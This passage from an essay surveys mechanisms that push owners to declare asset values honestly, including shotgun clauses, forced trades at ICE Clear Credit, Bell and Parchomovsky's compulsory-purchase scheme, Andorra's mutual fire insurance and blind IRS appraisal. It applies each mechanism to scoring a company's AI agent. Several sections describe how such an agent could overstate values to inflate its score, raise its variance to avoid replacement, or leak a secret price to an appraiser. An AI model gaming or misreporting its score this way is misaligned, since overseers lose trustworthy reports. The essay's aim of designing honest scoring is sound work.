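However, naming an honest price may not give her the best average result. If his valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, she does best by naming $600,000. She then has a 60 percent chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40 percent chance of losing the same amount. An explanation from Weyl and Zhang, who mention these clauses as relatives of the Harberger tax, applies here too. She is more likely to buy than to sell, so she wants a low price. She would name her true value only if she were equally likely to buy or sell at that price.

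If she knows his valuation, her price reveals even less about her own. Suppose he values a half share at $900,000. She can name a price just below that, let him buy, and gain almost $200,000. *Partnership Dissolution* shows that the clause becomes more efficient as one partner becomes more likely to learn the other's valuation. The partner who values the business more is then more likely to get it, but the price is based on the valuation of the partner who didn't name it.

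The clause is also risky for a partner who knows less about the business, because if she names the price, her better-informed partner can choose to buy or sell, whichever is profitable. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, note that many contracts contain these clauses but partners rarely use them. In their model, owners avoid naming such a price and instead make ordinary offers to buy or to sell.

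A partner without cash has no real choice between buying and selling. If he can raise only $300,000, his partner can name a price of $350,000 for a share worth $700,000 to each of them, and he has to sell. The law firm HCH Lawyers warns that a partner in this position may have to accept terms against his interests.

A company could use such a clause if its agent owned an asset jointly with an outside investor. An agent that named too high a price might have to buy the investor's half at that price. But if the agent's score included that half at the same inflated price, its score wouldn't fall, because it would just exchange cash for an equal amount of declared wealth.

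### A duty to buy as well as sell

With interchangeable goods, the owner doesn't need a partner. The rules can require her to sell a unit at her declared value to anyone who wants one, and to buy an identical unit at that price from anyone who offers one. Suppose steel trades at $600 a tonne, and an owner has 100 tonnes and $90,000 in cash. If she declares $500 a tonne, traders will buy her steel and resell it. If she declares $900, they will buy steel elsewhere for $600 and sell it to her.

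When the score counts declared values in full, these purchases don't lower it, because each tonne costs $900 and counts as $900. The agent loses only when its cash runs out, after it has bought 100 tonnes. It must then lower its price until nobody wants to sell to it. At $600 a tonne, its 200 tonnes are worth $120,000, but it would have had $150,000 if it had been honest from the start. If the company scores the agent before its cash runs out, the agent reports $180,000. The company therefore has to give traders enough time and let them sell as much as they like.

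The duty also fails if one owner holds nearly the whole supply. The token holder in the earlier example kept 97 million tokens while 3 million traded at 10 each. She could buy all 3 million for 30 million and still declare her original holding at 970 million. For a unique painting or building, the duty has no effect, because nobody can offer the owner a second one.

The clearing house ICE Clear Credit uses a similar rule for credit default swaps, which are standard contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Firms that use the clearing house must submit prices every business day, and ICE uses these to set official closing prices. The closing prices determine how much each firm must pay in as security, according to *Self-Regulatory Organizations; ICE Clear Credit LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2024), a decision by the SEC, the American securities regulator. A firm might therefore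 gain by submitting a false price.

To discourage this, ICE turns some of the submissions into real trades on selected days. A firm may have to buy at a loss if it submits too high a price, or sell at a loss if it submits too low a price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; ICE Clear Credit LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule* (2021) describes ICE's proposal to avoid forcing trades close to the official price. If that price was 100 and the normal gap between buying and selling prices was 2, ICE would usually force trades only below 99 or above 101. It argued that trades near the official price gave firms no reason to correct bad submissions. The notice doesn't measure how much forced trades improve accuracy, but the conditions are favourable, because the contracts are identical and the firms trade with their own money.

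### Naming a price for a compulsory purchase

In Bell and Parchomovsky's scheme, a government that wants a piece of land must either pay the owner's declared price or let her keep the land and pay a higher tax. If she then sells the land for less than she declared, she must pay the government the difference.

In their example, the city of Chicago wants to take a house that the county has assessed for tax at $200,000. Its market price is $250,000, and the owner values it at $300,000. If he declares $300,000 and the city abandons its plan, he pays tax on $240,000. At a 1 percent rate, his tax rises by $400 a year. If he then sells the house for $210,000, he must pay the city $90,000 and keeps only $120,000.

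Suppose he declares $400,000 instead. This costs him another $800 a year, or $8,000 over ten years if we ignore interest. If he never sells, the lie is profitable as long as the chance that the city will buy at that price is above about 7 percent. If he expects to sell at the market price after ten years, the lie also adds $100,000 to his payment to the city, so it is profitable only if the chance is above 52 percent.

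The payment on resale is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the tax, but it also hurts honest owners. An owner who truthfully declares $300,000 and later has to sell for $250,000 because of a divorce owes the city $50,000.

Bell and Parchomovsky accept that declarations will depend on how likely a purchase seems. An owner who is certain that the government will buy her land will declare what she thinks it is worth to the government, while one who thinks a purchase is impossible will declare the market price. They also saw that a city might announce projects just to increase its tax revenue, so they propose giving the extra tax to a charity of the owner's choice.

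A company could charge its agent in the same way when an overvalued asset finally sells. But this would deter the agent from overvaluing assets only if the company was still scoring the agent at the time of the sale.

### Fire insurance in Andorra

In 1882, the owners of 102 farms in Canillo, a parish in Andorra, founded a mutual fire insurance scheme. *La Crema* (Cabrales, Calvó-Armengol and Jackson, 2003) describes how it works. Once a year, each member declares a value for each of his buildings. If one burns down, he receives its declared value, and all the members, including him, share the cost in proportion to their declarations. Officials only have to check that the building burned. The scheme can therefore insure what a building is worth to its owner, even if nobody else would pay that much.

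A member who declares a higher value receives more if his own farm burns, but must contribute more when another member's does. If all the farms are equally likely to burn, the two effects cancel out on average whatever he declares. He in effect pays a fair premium, so a cautious farmer will declare roughly what he could lose. Plassmann and Tideman's tax schedule also in effect charges a fair premium, but it requires someone to estimate the risk.

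Cabrales and colleagues prove that everyone will be exactly honest only if all the properties have the same value. Otherwise, owners of cheaper properties declare slightly too little and owners of more expensive ones slightly too much. In their example of 100 households, half own property worth 10,000 and half property worth 30,000, and one property is certain to burn. If everyone else is honest, a poorer owner does best by declaring 9,925 and a richer one by declaring 30,077. The errors are much larger in small groups. With only two households, the poorer owner would declare 6,000.

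This incentive works only if the agent is cautious. An agent that cares only about its average score neither gains nor loses by misstating a value, so even a small reward for declared wealth would lead it to overstate. Overinsured owners may also be tempted to start a fire. In Canillo, members had a reason to watch one another because they would all have to pay for a fire, and only 21 fires were recorded between 1884 and 1950.

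### Selling a random sample

A company can check its agent's declarations by selling some of the assets itself. For example, it could pick one asset at random, with a chance proportional to its declared value, sell it, and divide the sale price by that value. It would then multiply the agent's total declared wealth by that ratio.

Suppose an agent owns a van worth 100 and a desk worth 50. If it declares both honestly, it scores 150 whichever one the company sells. If it declares the desk at 400, its total declared wealth is 500, and the company has an 80 percent chance of choosing the desk. The desk sells for an eighth of its declared value, so the agent scores an eighth of 500, or 62.5. If the company chooses the van instead, the agent scores 500, so its average score is still 150.

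The agent's average score stays the same whatever false values it declares, as long as it declares a value for every asset. The company doesn't need to estimate sale probabilities or set a tax rate. But lying makes the score more variable, which can help an agent that has to reach a target. If the company will replace the agent unless it scores 400, lying about the desk raises the agent's chance of staying from zero to 20 percent. Selling several assets would reduce the role of luck. A small fine based on the gap between each declared value and the sale price would also give agents that care only about their average score a reason to be honest.

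The method works best for a business with many assets of moderate value. If one unusual building makes up 90 percent of the agent's declared wealth, the company will have to sell it nine times out of ten. The company also needs independent buyers and enough time to find them. For a very large holding of shares or tokens, selling a small sample shows only what a few units are worth.

### Independent appraisal

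An expert can value a painting without anyone having to sell it. In the United States, taxpayers who donate art gain from a high valuation, which increases their tax deduction, while heirs gain from a low one, which reduces estate tax. The tax authority, the IRS, asks a panel of up to 25 art experts to review some of these valuations. The experts don't know who the taxpayer is or which tax is involved, so they can't tell whether a high or low valuation would benefit the taxpayer.

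The figures in the table come from the IRS's *The Art Advisory Panel of the Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2020 and 2024).

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 251 | 195 |
| Valuations accepted | 37% | 53% |
| Valuations raised | 35% | 15% |
| Valuations lowered | 27% | 32% |
| Change in total value | −18% | −2% |

The overall change in 2023 was small because large corrections in both directions mostly offset each other. The panel added 49 percent to the total value of the items it raised and took 46 percent off the total for those it lowered. These items came from tax returns that the IRS had chosen to audit, so they don't show how often taxpayers in general misstate values. The panel's figures are also opinions, and the IRS's appraisers adopted only 63 percent of them in full that year.

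A company could use a similar blind review for its agent's unusual assets. The agent must not choose or pay the expert, or supply all the evidence. The IRS panel does see the taxpayer's own figure, which could influence its judgement, so the company might do better to hide the agent's declaration from the expert.

But experts can be lazy, and a company often can't tell a careful valuation from a guess. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues, 2018) suggests occasionally selling the asset to the expert. The method reverses the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The expert declares a value, the company reveals a price it has secretly drawn, and he must buy at that price if it is no higher than his declaration. He may pay too much if he overstates the value, or miss a bargain if he understates it.

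In one of their examples, a car could be worth anything from $0 to $80,000, and inspecting it costs $200. The company sets a price of $40,000 with a probability of about 2 percent, and otherwise sets a price too high for a sale. At $40,000, an expert who has inspected the car buys it only if it is worth at least that much, so the offer is worth an average of $10,000 to him. A 2 percent chance of the offer is worth $200, so a slightly higher chance makes the inspection worthwhile. The company also needs a tiny chance of drawing any other price in the range, so that the expert has a reason to report the exact value.

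This method can work for a unique asset if the expert would want to own it and can afford to buy it. The company must know roughly how much such assets vary in value, unless the expert already knows what this one is worth. He reports what the asset is worth to him, which may differ from what it is worth to the company. Because he risks his own money and gains nothing from the agent's score, he can check an agent that overstates the asset's value. But the agent must not learn the secret price. If it told the expert, he could declare a value just above that price and buy the asset without revealing what it was worth.
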